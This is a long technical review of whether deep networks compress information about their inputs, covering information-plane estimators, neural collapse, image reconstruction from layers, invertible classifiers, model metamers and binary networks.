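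In the last two rows, the unit's incoming weights then become 10 or 50 times as large. The gaps between outputs grow while the noise stays the same, so the lost bit returns. The outputs of a linear unit can grow this way, as can the positive outputs of a ReLU, but those of a tanh unit cannot because they are bounded. The result also depends on the noise level. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.002 instead of 0.1, the outputs in the second row would be 10 standard deviations apart and would carry 2 bits.

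Goldfeld and colleagues trained a similar unit, with tanh and noise of 0.01. Its inputs were −3, −1 and 1 in one category and 3 in the other. The weight started at zero, where all four inputs give the same output. As it grew, the outputs first moved apart, which raised the information to 2 bits. Then the flat end of the tanh curve squeezed the three outputs of the first category together. Two of them merged at around epoch 1,000, which lowered the information to 1.5 bits, and the third joined them at around epoch 10,000, which lowered it to 0.81 bits, the entropy of the label.

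When the researchers used much more noise, those three outputs were indistinguishable from the start, and the information only rose as the two categories separated. The same movement of points can therefore appear as compression or as an increase in information, depending on the amount of noise.

### Which noisy networks compressed

The main experiments used the task and layer sizes of the 2017 network. One version added a rule that kept each layer's weight matrix close to orthonormal, meaning that its rows are at right angles to each other and have length 1. This prevented the weights from growing enough to saturate many units.

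| Hidden units | Noise | Compression | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 0.005 | Yes | 97% |
| Tanh, near-orthonormal weights | 0.005 | No, apart from small early changes | 98% |
| Linear | 0.01 | Yes | 89% |

Compression, meaning a real fall in I(X;T), can therefore happen. In the first network, the information in the fifth hidden layer rose until epoch 28 and dropped from about epoch 80, when the points began to form clusters. Each cluster contained mostly inputs from one category. In the network with near-orthonormal weights, the points formed no tight clusters, and distances within a category did not become much smaller than distances between categories.

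The linear network shows that clustering doesn't require saturation. Goldfeld and colleagues attribute the network's compression to several clusters forming and to the layers narrowing. The linear networks of Saxe and colleagues did not compress, but they were trained on a different task and without noise.

ReLU produced almost no compression. Many outputs piled up at zero, which lowers the information, but the positive ones kept moving further apart, which raises it, as in the last two rows of the four-input table. Functions that do not saturate can still compress. In a small example with two leaky ReLU units in a row, the four inputs of one category first spread out and then came together, and the information fell as they came together.

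The network with near-orthonormal weights generalised slightly better than the one that compressed. In the compressing network, the loss on new data started to rise at around epoch 3,200, while the fourth and fifth layers were still compressing. This is good evidence that a network can generalise without compressing, this time using a meaningful measure of information. It is weaker evidence that compression is harmful, because the difference is only one percentage point and keeping the weights near-orthonormal could have improved generalisation in some other way.

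### What the binned curves measured

Goldfeld and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the binned activity in the noisy networks. Its values differed from I(X;T), but the two rose and fell together. In a noiseless network, the binned estimate of I(X;T) equals this entropy, so the 2017 curves and those of Saxe and colleagues measured how tightly the points had clustered at the scale of the bins.

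In wide layers, the binned estimate can miss clustering. The researchers divided the activity of each unit in a noiseless MNIST network into two bins, negative and positive. The estimate stayed at about 13.3 bits, or log₂ 10,000, in all layers throughout training, because nearly every one of the 10,000 test digits still had its own pattern of signs. A layer of 128 units allows 2¹²⁸ such patterns. Yet the digits did cluster in the two fully connected layers, where distances within a category were clearly smaller than distances between categories after a single epoch. Binned entropy also fell gradually in most single units of the first of these layers. The two convolutional layers separated the categories much less.

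The tutorial *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that the compression curves reflect clustering. Geiger takes the broader view that points can also end up in fewer bins because the whole set has shrunk, without forming clusters. Penalties on large weights tend to shrink the set, while saturation tends to cluster the points. A fixed-resolution estimator cannot distinguish shrinking from clustering, though only clustering by category also explains why I(T;Y) appears to rise.

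Geiger compared 20 studies of information planes. Five found no compression and nine had mixed results, so compression is less common than the 2017 experiment suggested. Six of the studies disputed a causal link between compression and generalisation. He adds that convolutional layers generally keep nearly every image distinct throughout training, and that networks designed to be exactly invertible can still classify well. A good classifier therefore doesn't need a minimal representation in its hidden layers, at least if minimal means having a low I(X;T).

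Estimates of label information can also be badly wrong, even though the true value is always finite. Geiger cites a study in which an MNIST network was about 97% accurate, but its last layer was estimated to carry only 1 bit about the digit. Classifying ten equally common digits that accurately requires at least 3 bits.

One study in the review trained a larger noisy network, an 18-layer ResNet, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. I(X;T) fell late in training when the loss function included a mild penalty on the spread of the activity. Without the penalty, compression seemed to be absent. This fits a geometric explanation, since the penalty acts directly on the distances between points. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), Nothnagel and Geiger still gave this kind of geometry as the reason to distrust information planes of noiseless networks.

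### Kernel estimates for VGG-16

Kristoffer Wickstrøm and colleagues were the first to trace information planes for all of VGG-16, using CIFAR-10. Geiger and Spiridonov and colleagues both describe their results. Their estimator avoids bins and probability densities. It starts with a table, A, of how similar the activity is for every pair of n images. Each entry is close to 1/n if the two patterns are close together and to 0 if they are far apart. The entropy is then

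S(A) = log₂ tr(A^α) / (1 − α)

where tr adds up the diagonal of the matrix and α is a number just above 1, such as 1.01. If all n patterns are far apart, S is log₂ n. If they form ten equally large, tight clusters, S is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. To obtain mutual information, the researchers add the entropies of the input and the layer and subtract their joint entropy, which comes from a table that combines both similarities.

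In the deeper layers of VGG-16, the estimates showed fitting followed by compression. A fully connected MNIST network showed the same two phases with both tanh and ReLU. But in a smaller convolutional network trained on MNIST, only the output layer compressed, and the estimates for the earlier layers stayed high throughout. Compression therefore depended on the depth and type of network as well as the activation function.

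These results extend the two-phase pattern to a much larger network, but they do not show that VGG-16 lost information, because this estimate, too, falls when images of the same category merely move closer together. The width of the kernel, the curve that turns distances into similarities, determines how close two patterns must be to count as similar. Wickstrøm and colleagues learned this width from the data. An earlier study with a related estimator set it by a rule of thumb and found no compression in a small convolutional network, despite its sigmoid units. Later researchers criticised the rule because rescaling the activity alone could change its results.

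In VGG-16, the estimates also violated the data processing inequality at one layer, another sign that they differ from the true information. Another study of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 trained a separate neural network to estimate the information. It found that deep layers compressed from the first epoch, not after a fitting phase. By the end of training, it estimated that the last few layers held more information about the label than about the whole image, which is impossible. The two studies agree that deep layers appear to compress more than early ones, but disagree about when the compression happens.

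### Neural collapse

In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse, a now well-studied extreme form of clustering that happens when training continues long after a classifier has fitted its labels. In the last hidden layer, the activity patterns for all training images of a category converge to their average. The averages of different categories move as far apart as possible and become equally spaced, so three categories form an equilateral triangle.

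Complete collapse would leave only the category. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) links collapse to the information bottleneck but points out that it loses too much information to preserve the distribution of the data. In a noiseless network, though, even tiny differences between the patterns for images of the same category identify the images, so I(X;T) falls only if patterns merge exactly.

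Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, derive compression from this process. They add a small amount of Gaussian noise to the last hidden layer and ask how much information about the image remains once the label is known. They prove that this surplus, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), satisfies

I(X;T) − I(T;Y) ≤ V / (2σ²)

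where V is the average squared distance of a pattern from the average of its category, after dividing all activity by its largest size, and σ² is the variance of the noise on the same scale.

In the second row of the four-input table, the limit is 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits, which is almost exactly the true surplus. In the first row, the limit is 18 bits, although the true surplus is only 1 bit. The formula therefore guarantees compression when the clusters are tight, but its limit is too loose to be of much use when the points are spread out.

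The noise here grows in proportion to the largest activity, whereas Goldfeld and colleagues kept it fixed. Multiplying all the weights by 50 would not bring back the lost bit, because the noise would also become 50 times as strong. The measure therefore responds to clustering but not to overall shrinking or growth. As a result, the two studies could give opposite answers for a network whose clusters tighten while its activity grows.

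Sakamoto and Sato next study timing in networks trained with a squared-error loss and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They prove that the loss becomes small after a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the step size. The distances within categories become small after a number proportional to 1/(λη), where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the second number ten times as large and doesn't change the first. This could explain why compression comes so long after fitting, without relying on gradient noise. However, the proof only gives times by which each change must have happened, so it doesn't rule out an earlier collapse. It also requires special starting weights, smooth activation functions and layers of particular widths.

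The experiments support the predicted order. In ReLU networks trained on MNIST, the distances within categories fell late in training, but sooner with stronger weight decay. The estimated surplus information followed, with a slight delay at the strongest settings. This agrees with the earlier finding that ReLU networks compress when training penalises large weights. The researchers made the starting weights eight times as large as usual to produce grokking, in which a network improves on new data long after it has fitted its training data. The lag may therefore be smaller in ordinary training.

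These layers had 200 units, too many for binning, so Sakamoto and Sato used a method from Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues' *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023). They first compressed the images and the activity patterns to four numbers each, then estimated the entropies from the distances between neighbouring points. By the data processing inequality, the compressed versions cannot share more information than the originals, though they may share less. Estimating the entropies introduces its own errors. Some of the mutual information estimates were negative, which the true value never is, so only their downward trend is informative. A kernel-based measure of statistical dependence showed the same trend.

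The same paper gives a reason why clustering could help generalisation. If m is the distance from a category's average to the boundary with another category, and v is the variance of the patterns around that average, then at most 1/(1 + m²/v) of the category's images can fall on the wrong side. This limit is 10% when m is three standard deviations and about 1% when m is ten. Here v must be the variance for new images, which Sakamoto and Sato prove approaches the variance for the training images as the number of examples per category grows. Tight clusters that are far apart are therefore sufficient for accurate classification, but they are not necessary, because the network with near-orthonormal weights reached 98% accuracy without them.

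## How much of the input can be recovered from deep layers

Researchers can test whether a layer has lost image detail by trying to rebuild the image from the activity of the whole layer. This is more direct than measuring the information in single units or the clustering of activity patterns, because single units can carry less information, and patterns can cluster, while the layer as a whole keeps the detail.

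### Rebuilding images from AlexNet

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, did this by searching for a matching image. They recorded the activity Φ₀ that a photograph produced in one layer of a copy of AlexNet. They then started from random noise and used gradient descent on the pixels to minimise

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

Here Φ(x) is the activity that the current image x produces. R is a penalty on extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its strength. The penalty acts as an image prior, an assumption about what images look like.

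The search recovered the photograph faithfully from the convolutional layers, though with more blur at each stage. From the fully connected layers, it produced parts like those in the original, but rearranged. A picture of a flamingo came back as several flamingos, or pieces of them, in different places and sizes. Such images produced activity in the last layer that differed from the photograph's by only 8.5% on average, so the two were hardly distinguishable there. With a much weaker penalty, the activity still matched closely, but the images barely resembled natural ones.

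In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) instead trained a separate decoder network for each layer to predict the image's pixels from the layer's activity. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the average of all natural images that could have produced that activity. For example, if a layer responds identically to dark and bright versions of a scene, the best prediction has medium brightness. Blur in the decoded image therefore shows which details the layer's activity leaves undetermined.

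Their decoders recovered the colours and rough positions of objects from every layer, even from the 1,000 category scores at the end. Fine detail faded with depth, and the reconstruction error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method had lost colour and position in the late layers, probably because these properties change late activity only slightly. Its search can therefore settle on an image with the wrong colours, whereas a trained decoder can learn to amplify small but consistent differences.

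A trained decoder can also fill in detail that the layer does not contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this with HOG, a hand-designed summary of the edge directions in an image. They computed HOG from greyscale pictures, so it contained no colour, but the decoder often coloured sky, grass and trees correctly and occasionally chose a wrong colour. It also reproduced overall brightness well, although HOG largely removes it. Multiplying the pixel values by 10 or 0.1 hardly changed the result, so the decoder must have inferred brightness from the pattern of edges. Correct brightness in a reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a layer represents brightness.

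A test with a single photograph gives better evidence that colour can be recovered. Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple to green or blue, and the decoder recovered the new colour from the category scores. A decoder that only guessed typical colours would be unlikely to produce a blue apple. The reconstruction depended little on the five highest scores, so most of the detail was in the small scores of unlikely categories.

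To estimate how much detail AlexNet lost by being trained to classify, they also retrained its weights together with the decoder, solely for reconstruction. The decoder could then rebuild the image almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer, and its errors for the fully connected layers fell sharply. The architecture could therefore preserve much more detail than the classifier kept in a recoverable form.

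### Newer networks and other training goals

Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, trained decoders for two image networks with the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with their captions, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions and predict hidden parts of images, among other tasks. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the final layer of either network has 14 × 14 × 768 values, as many as there are in the image's three colour channels, so the layer's size doesn't force any loss of information.

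Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals than those from SigLIP at all four image sizes tested. The different training goal is the most likely explanation, although SigLIP2 was also trained on captions in more languages. Allakhverdov and colleagues measured closeness indirectly, by comparing an image network's responses to each reconstruction and its original rather than by measuring pixel errors.

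They also found that these features encode colour simply enough for a linear operation to change it, even at the end of the network. Applying one fixed rotation or reflection to the feature vector at every location made the decoder swap red and blue in its output.

*DecQ* (2026) shows that existing decoders for SigLIP2 and DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, lose some background colours, written text and fine textures. But *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) shows that images can be reconstructed from only four DINOv2 vectors that do not correspond to any image location. As with AlexNet, part of this result may come from what the decoder has learned about natural images.

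A noiseless layer might preserve an image only in tiny differences between activity patterns, which any noise would erase. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani tested this in *Readout Representation* (2025) by adding noise to the activity before reconstructing the image. In the lower and middle layers of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, they recovered pixels that had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the original ones, even when the noisy activity had a correlation of only 0.3 with the original activity. Lower and middle layers of DINOv2 gave similar results, as did the lower layers of CLIP, another network trained on captions. These layers represent image detail redundantly across many units, so the detail doesn't necessarily become fragile when each unit carries less information.

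### A classifier that can run backwards

Reconstructions from ordinary networks are imperfect, which leaves open whether a good classifier has to lose information. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) showed that it does not have to, by building i-RevNet, a classifier whose input can be calculated exactly from any layer before the final read-out.

Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

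a′ = S(b)

b′ = a + F(b)

F consists of three convolutions with ReLUs, and S either leaves its input alone or rearranges it. Where an ordinary network would shrink the image by discarding values, S moves each 2 × 2 square of values into four separate channels. To run the block backwards, one computes

b = S⁻¹(a′)

a = b′ − F(b)

F need not be invertible, because the block passes on b, so F(b) can be recalculated and subtracted. Suppose a = 5, b = 2, S does nothing, and F squares its input, which is not invertible because 2 and −2 have the same square. The output is a′ = 2 and b′ = 5 + 2² = 9. The first number gives b = 2, and subtracting 2² from the second gives a = 5.

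The table compares two versions with ordinary networks on ImageNet. RevNet is an earlier design with similar blocks but some steps that lose information.

| Network | Error on validation images | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, wider layers | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, layers the size of the image | 26.7% | 29 million |

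With about as many parameters as ResNet-50, the invertible network made 2 percentage points more errors. A wider version matched ResNet-50's error rate but needed about seven times as many parameters. Running the smaller version backwards recovered ImageNet images with a relative error of about 3 in a million, close to the limit of the computer's precision.

In these networks, I(X;T) equals the entropy of the input in every layer before the final read-out and throughout training, so no compression occurs in those layers. The networks still classify photographs about as well as ordinary networks do, which shows that good classification doesn't require losing input information before the read-out. The read-out does lose information, since it averages each channel over the image and reduces the result to 1,000 scores.

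Category information still became easier to use with depth. Jacobsen and colleagues trained linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers on the layers of the smaller i-RevNet, using 100 ImageNet categories. Accuracy rose from layer to layer, much as it did in a ResNet. In the final layer, accuracy dropped noticeably only when they kept fewer than about 200 of the directions in which activity varied most.

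One defense of the bottleneck idea is that an invertible network may still make irrelevant detail too faint to use. *Are Deep Neural Architectures Losing Information?* (2020) makes this point about image noise, which an invertible network can shrink to values extremely close to zero without losing it. Suppose brightness has a variance of 1 and a network multiplies it by 0.001. If the next stage adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, its output carries only about 0.007 bits of information about brightness, compared with 6.6 bits without the shrinking.

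i-RevNet does shrink many differences between images. Jacobsen and colleagues calculated how strongly small changes to a typical photograph affected the final representation. Of about 150,000 independent directions of change, 1,000 accounted for 80% of the total squared effect and 10,000 for 97%. With added noise or coarse bins, such a network might therefore appear to lose information. The experiment refutes the claim that I(X;T) must fall, but a good classifier may still have to make irrelevant detail less prominent.

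### What each layer passes on

In ordinary networks, whole-image reconstructions combine the losses of all earlier layers with whatever the decoder fills in. Spiridonov and colleagues isolated single layers in nine ImageNet networks by asking how well a layer's output reveals the input to that same layer. They took the small patch of input that a layer's filters read at one location, usually 3 × 3 positions in every channel, and the output at that location. A linear decoder learned from 40,000 patches to reconstruct the input from the output, and they scored it on 8,000 others:

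R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the input)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than always guessing the average patch.

Among layers with filters wider than one pixel, the score fell with depth in seven networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, from close to 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last. In MobileNetV2, it fell only to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.49 in the second-to-last of these layers to 0.79 in the last.

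How much of the input can be recovered depends less on a layer's depth than on how much the layer compresses its input. A filter that reads 3 × 3 positions in 128 channels receives 1,152 numbers, so a layer with 128 such filters has nine times as many inputs as outputs. This ratio usually overstates the compression, because the inputs tend to vary together. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore measured effective compression, which is the number of independent directions needed to cover 98% of the input's variance, divided by the number of output channels. The table shows effective compression for four ResNet-50 layers that all have 1,152 inputs and 128 outputs.

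| Layer, in order of depth | Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

The second layer's input varied in about half as many directions, which may explain why its score was higher than depth or size alone would suggest. Across the networks with enough layers to analyse, the rank correlation between effective compression and R² ranged from −0.55 to −0.91. In ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, which alternate between different kinds of layer, depth was not a significant predictor.

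### How much of the loss comes from training

Spiridonov and colleagues compared each trained layer with a random layer of the same shape that received the same input patches. They tested 13 networks, including four trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Averaged over layers, training lowered R² in ten networks and raised it in three. The average effects ranged from −0.10 in AlexNet to +0.04 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and several were too small to distinguish from the effect of choosing a different decoder. Within SqueezeNet, training raised R² by 0.17 in layers that reduce the number of channels but lowered it by 0.13 in layers with wider filters.

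Training can have a small average effect on R² because larger effects cancel out. A layer's weights determine which directions of the input it responds to and how strongly it stretches each one. Giving a random layer the trained directions raised R² in 11 of the 13 networks. Giving it the trained amounts of stretching lowered R² in all 13, as did making its units active as rarely as the trained ones. In ResNet-50, these three changes shifted R² by +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022 respectively, while the overall effect of training was −0.003. No single property explained the effect of training in every network.

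This comparison changes the weights of only one layer, so it misses how training changes that layer's input. That effect can be large. The last layer of VGG-16 scored 0.98 when the network had learned the 10 categories of CIFAR-10 and 0.75 when it had learned the 100 of CIFAR-100. The gap was nearly the same when the last layer's weights were random, so it came from the layer's inputs. A plausible explanation is that earlier layers trained on 10 categories leave less variation for the last layer to pass on.

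A high score in a late layer therefore doesn't mean that the original image can be recovered. If earlier layers had reduced every image to its category, a later layer could reproduce its input perfectly and score 1 without containing any detail about the image beyond that category.

A low score doesn't prove that the network has lost the detail either. Neighbouring outputs depend on overlapping patches, so detail missing from one output may be recoverable from those nearby. The four ResNet-50 layers in the table reduce each patch from 1,152 numbers to 128, but they have as many output channels as input channels. Shortcut connections can also carry the input around a layer. The convolutions inside an i-RevNet block could score poorly even though the block loses nothing.

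R² can also rank layers differently from mutual information, because it gives most weight to the directions in which the input varies most. Spiridonov and colleagues showed this with simplified linear layers and artificial, normally distributed patches, for which they could calculate both measures exactly. In two of the four layers they modelled, trained filters carried less mutual information than random ones but had a higher R² when there was little noise. A fall in R² therefore does not establish that I(X;T) has fallen.

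### Differences that networks ignore and people notice

A network can preserve much detail in its layers and still base its answer on very little of it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), using a modified i-RevNet with no averaging or extra weights at the end. The first 1,000 numbers of its final layer are the ImageNet category scores, and its answer depends only on these. The network's error was 29.5%, between those of VGG-19 and ResNet-18.

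The researchers took the category scores from one image and the unused numbers from another, and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image but gave exactly the same 1,000 category probabilities as the first. Gradient descent produced similar pictures for ResNet-152, an ordinary network, so the problem also affects networks that are not invertible.

The unused numbers also contained category information. On handwritten digits, a new classifier trained only on them did even better than the network's own scores. Jacobsen and colleagues trace this to cross-entropy. Because the network is invertible, the total information about the label divides exactly into two parts:

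I(Y;X) = I(Y;Zₛ) + I(Y;Zₙ|Zₛ)

Zₛ stands for the category scores and Zₙ for the unused numbers. Training rewards scores that carry information about the label. Once the scores predict the training labels, training does not reward the use of further evidence, even the evidence people would rely on.

To test the consequences, the researchers added a single pixel to each digit image, whose position revealed the digit. Ordinary training brought the error on these images to zero. When they removed the pixel, the error rose to 74% for a ResNet and 57% for the invertible network. They then reduced the invertible network's error without the pixel to 35% by adding a loss term that penalised label information in the unused numbers.

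This experiment shows a risk in how the bottleneck defines relevance. In the training images, the extra pixel alone identifies the label, so a representation that encodes only the digit indicated by that pixel contains all the information about the label and nothing else. That representation is ideal under the bottleneck objective, but it ignores the digit's shape and fails without the pixel.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether people and networks ignore the same differences between images. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity as a natural image at some stage of a network. Feather and colleagues made metamers much as Mahendran and Vedaldi had made their reconstructions, but left out the image prior, which makes pictures look more natural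 and so could hide differences between the network and human vision.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard networks, they recognised metamers from early stages well, but their accuracy on metamers from the latest stages was close to chance, about 6%. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, though the networks still classified them like the originals. Self-supervised networks gave similar results, so training on category labels is not the cause. Metamers from networks trained to rely less on texture were no easier to recognise.

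These results are compatible with the recovery of colour and position from late layers. A trained decoder only has to identify which natural image produced the activity, whereas a metamer can be any arrangement of pixels. Late activity can therefore greatly narrow down which photograph a network received without distinguishing that photograph from noise. The matches are also approximate, so metamers do not prove that both images produce identical activity in the layer.

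Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than natural images. This method trains a network on images with tiny changes chosen to make it give wrong answers. But Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that it can also make networks more likely to miss small changes that alter an object's true category. The findings concern different images, since metamers start from noise and may end up far from the original, so training a network to ignore small changes can plausibly improve one result and worsen the other.

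Much of what a network ignores seems to be peculiar to that network. Feather and colleagues found that other networks generally failed to recognise the late metamers of a standard ResNet-50, and that metamers which other networks recognised were also easier for people to recognise. Individual people might have similar peculiarities, but researchers cannot test for them in the same way without access to all the activity in a brain. Changes to training and architecture reduced the networks' peculiarities, so learning to recognise objects does not seem to make them unavoidable. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports the view that much of what a network ignores is specific to it. Late-layer metamers of single networks were again unrecognisable, but images that matched the late layers of several networks at once could look natural and recognisable.

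## Discrete networks, compression and generalisation

Much of the dispute about compression comes from having to choose bins or noise levels for units whose activity varies continuously. If every unit can take only a few values, a layer has a finite number of activity patterns, and a researcher can count how often each one occurs. When the layer also responds identically every time it receives the same input, knowing the input leaves no uncertainty about the activity. H(T|X) is then 0, and

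I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T)

For example, a layer that responds to eight equally likely images with four patterns, each shared by two images, carries 2 bits of information about the image. If training merges the patterns until four images share each one, the layer carries 1 bit. In such a network, I(X;T) can fall only if the layer stops distinguishing between some images.

### Quantised networks

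Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, note that every network on a computer is already discrete, since a 32-bit number has at most 2³² values. Layers lose almost no information at that precision, so the researchers rounded each unit's activity to 8 bits, or 256 values, during training. Each layer received only the rounded output of the one before. Bins applied afterwards ignore differences that the network can still use, whereas these networks could use only the rounded values.

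They trained networks with tanh and with ReLU on the 12-bit task from 2017, repeating each experiment 50 times, and calculated the information over all 4,096 patterns. The output layer compressed in both kinds of network. With tanh, the last hidden layer also compressed, while the earlier ones stayed almost constant. With ReLU, no hidden layer had a compression phase, and information in the last hidden layer rose slightly after about 1,800 epochs.

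The difference between tanh and ReLU that Saxe and colleagues reported therefore doesn't depend on binning after training. Their explanation may still apply, because rounding to equally spaced values merges the outputs of a saturated tanh unit much as equal bins do. But in a discrete network, this merging removes information that later layers cannot recover.

Compression also depends on the precision. With 4 bits per unit, more layers lost information and the results resembled those from binning, but the networks fitted the task less well. Lorenzen and colleagues take this as a sign that binning can leave out information a network needs.

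On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues used ReLU layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units. Small compression phases appeared around epoch 1,500, but the two-unit layer limited accuracy to about 90%. Networks with wider layers were more than 95% accurate, and nearly all their layers stayed at the maximum information throughout training. They conclude that exact information planes are of limited use for analysing such networks.

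### How many images an entropy estimate needs

A flat line at the maximum can also result from using too few images. Entropy estimated from N images cannot exceed log₂ N, the value it takes when every image produces a different pattern. Twenty independent units that are each on half the time have an entropy of 20 bits, but 1,000 samples can give an estimate of at most 9.97 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger demonstrated the problem with artificial binary units whose true entropy they knew. Their estimates began to fall short of the true entropy at seven or eight units and levelled off near log₂ N.

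Nothnagel and Geiger combine these tests with an earlier theoretical result to work out how many samples are enough for a reliable estimate in binary layers. About 800 samples are enough for seven units, which have 128 possible patterns, and 10,000 are enough for ten units, which have 1,024. An earlier study of binary networks had used 60,000 images with layers of 20 units, which allow about a million patterns. For a layer of eight units with 8 bits each, as in the quantised networks, Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that a reliable estimate could require about 10³⁵ samples.

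This criticism applies to the MNIST results of Lorenzen and colleagues, because the digits are only a sample of all possible handwritten digits. It does not undermine their results on the 12-bit task, where they ran every possible input and so did not need to estimate anything from a sample. Nothnagel and Geiger used only a fifth of those patterns, about 800, which introduced an avoidable sampling error.

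### Compression in 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger trained networks whose fully connected hidden units output only 0 or 1, though the weights were still continuous. A unit that switches between two values has no useful slope for gradient descent, so during the backward pass they treated the switch as a line with a slope of 1 for inputs between −1 and 1, and as flat elsewhere.

The researchers ran each of 125 experiments three times, training 375 networks for 3,000 epochs each. The data sets were the 12-bit task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Most experiments varied the strength of weight decay, and the others varied the width of certain layers. They analysed only small layers, mostly of ten units.

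They summarised each layer's path with a compression factor:

ρ = (highest I(X;T) − average I(X;T) over the last 50 epochs) / highest I(X;T)

A layer that peaks at 8 bits and ends at 6 has a compression factor of 25%. In the weight-decay experiments, the large majority of factors were at least 25%. Stronger weight decay tended to increase compression on the 12-bit task and CIFAR-10, but its effect was less clear on the other two data sets.

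The factor is positive whenever information peaks before the final epoch, even if it is rising again in the last epochs, so it doesn't test whether compression follows a fitting phase. In the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger describe in detail, information was highest at the first epoch. They suggest that small random weights already produce varied patterns of zeros and ones in a binary network. In an ordinary network, the same weights produce activity close to zero, which fills only a few bins, so the binned estimate starts low and has room to rise.

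Three of their networks compressed in quite different ways:

- On MNIST, the last hidden layer of a network with 96.8% accuracy lost most of its information within the first hundred epochs. It ended just above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests that it had about one pattern left for each digit.
- On FashionMNIST, the last hidden layer of a small network compressed at first, but its information then rose towards that of the layer before it. If the two amounts become equal, the last layer only relabels the patterns it receives, and the network could do without it.
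- On CIFAR-10, I(X;T) fell early, faster than I(T;Y) rose. This is roughly the reverse of the order in the 2017 experiment. The network was only 53.3% accurate.

The bottleneck account predicts a layer that keeps category information and little else, and the MNIST network is the clearest example. But it reached this state early in training, not through a long second phase.

### Whether the compressed networks were more accurate

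Nothnagel and Geiger then compared I(X;T) with accuracy on held-out data, averaging both over the last 50 epochs. The table gives the rank correlations for the last hidden layer. A negative value means networks with less information about the input tended to be more accurate. Asterisks mark correlations that were not statistically significant.

| Network (units per hidden layer) | 12-bit task | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
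|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 6, 4 | 0.55 | – | – | – |
| 1024, 20, 20, 20, 10 | – | −0.76 | −0.36 | – |
| 50, 10, 10 | – | 0.38 | 0.77 | – |
| Bottleneck, with one layer of 2 to 10 units | – | 0.68 | 0.86 | – |
| Hourglass, which widens again after that layer | – | 0.78 | 0.60 | – |
| LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | – | −0.57 | −0.29* | −0.64 |
| LeNet-5 with smaller layers | – | – | – | −0.26* |
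| LeNet-5 with layers of varying width | – | – | – | 0.49 |

Compression went with higher accuracy in some networks and lower accuracy in others, even on the same data. Narrow layers explain some of the cases where it went with lower accuracy. A layer of two binary units can produce only four patterns, too few to separate ten categories, so the narrowest bottleneck and hourglass networks had to be both compressed and inaccurate.

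Weight decay complicates the other correlations because it affects both I(X;T) and accuracy. In the large fully connected network on MNIST, stronger weight decay raised I(X;T) and lowered accuracy, which produced the strong negative correlation. In the small network on FashionMNIST, both rose with moderate weight decay and then dropped. On CIFAR-10, accuracy in the smaller version of LeNet-5 also rose and then fell, so the sign of the correlation could depend on which strengths the researchers tested.

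Nothnagel and Geiger point out that a representation can have low I(X;T) either because it has lost only irrelevant detail or because it has also lost information about the category, so I(X;T) alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

### Theorems that link information to generalisation

A theorem could still show that compression helps when everything else is equal. An early attempt in Shwartz-Ziv's thesis bounds the gap between training loss and expected loss by an amount that grows with 2^I(X;T). Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, call the proof of this bound incomplete and cite a counterexample to the bound for networks that learn their representation from the same examples used to compute the training loss.

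A network that memorises its training examples shows the problem. Suppose half of all images have label 1 and half have label 0, and the network's representation T is 1 for training images with label 1 and 0 for every other image. The network makes no errors in training but is wrong about half of new images. Since T has only two values, I(X;T) is at most 1 bit. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the early formula would limit the gap between training and test error to about 0.02, but the true gap is about 0.5.

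Kawaguchi and colleagues first prove a result for a representation chosen independently of the training examples, as when a researcher takes layers from an existing network and trains only the layers after them. With n examples, the gap is at most roughly proportional to

√[(I(X;T|Y) + 1) / n]

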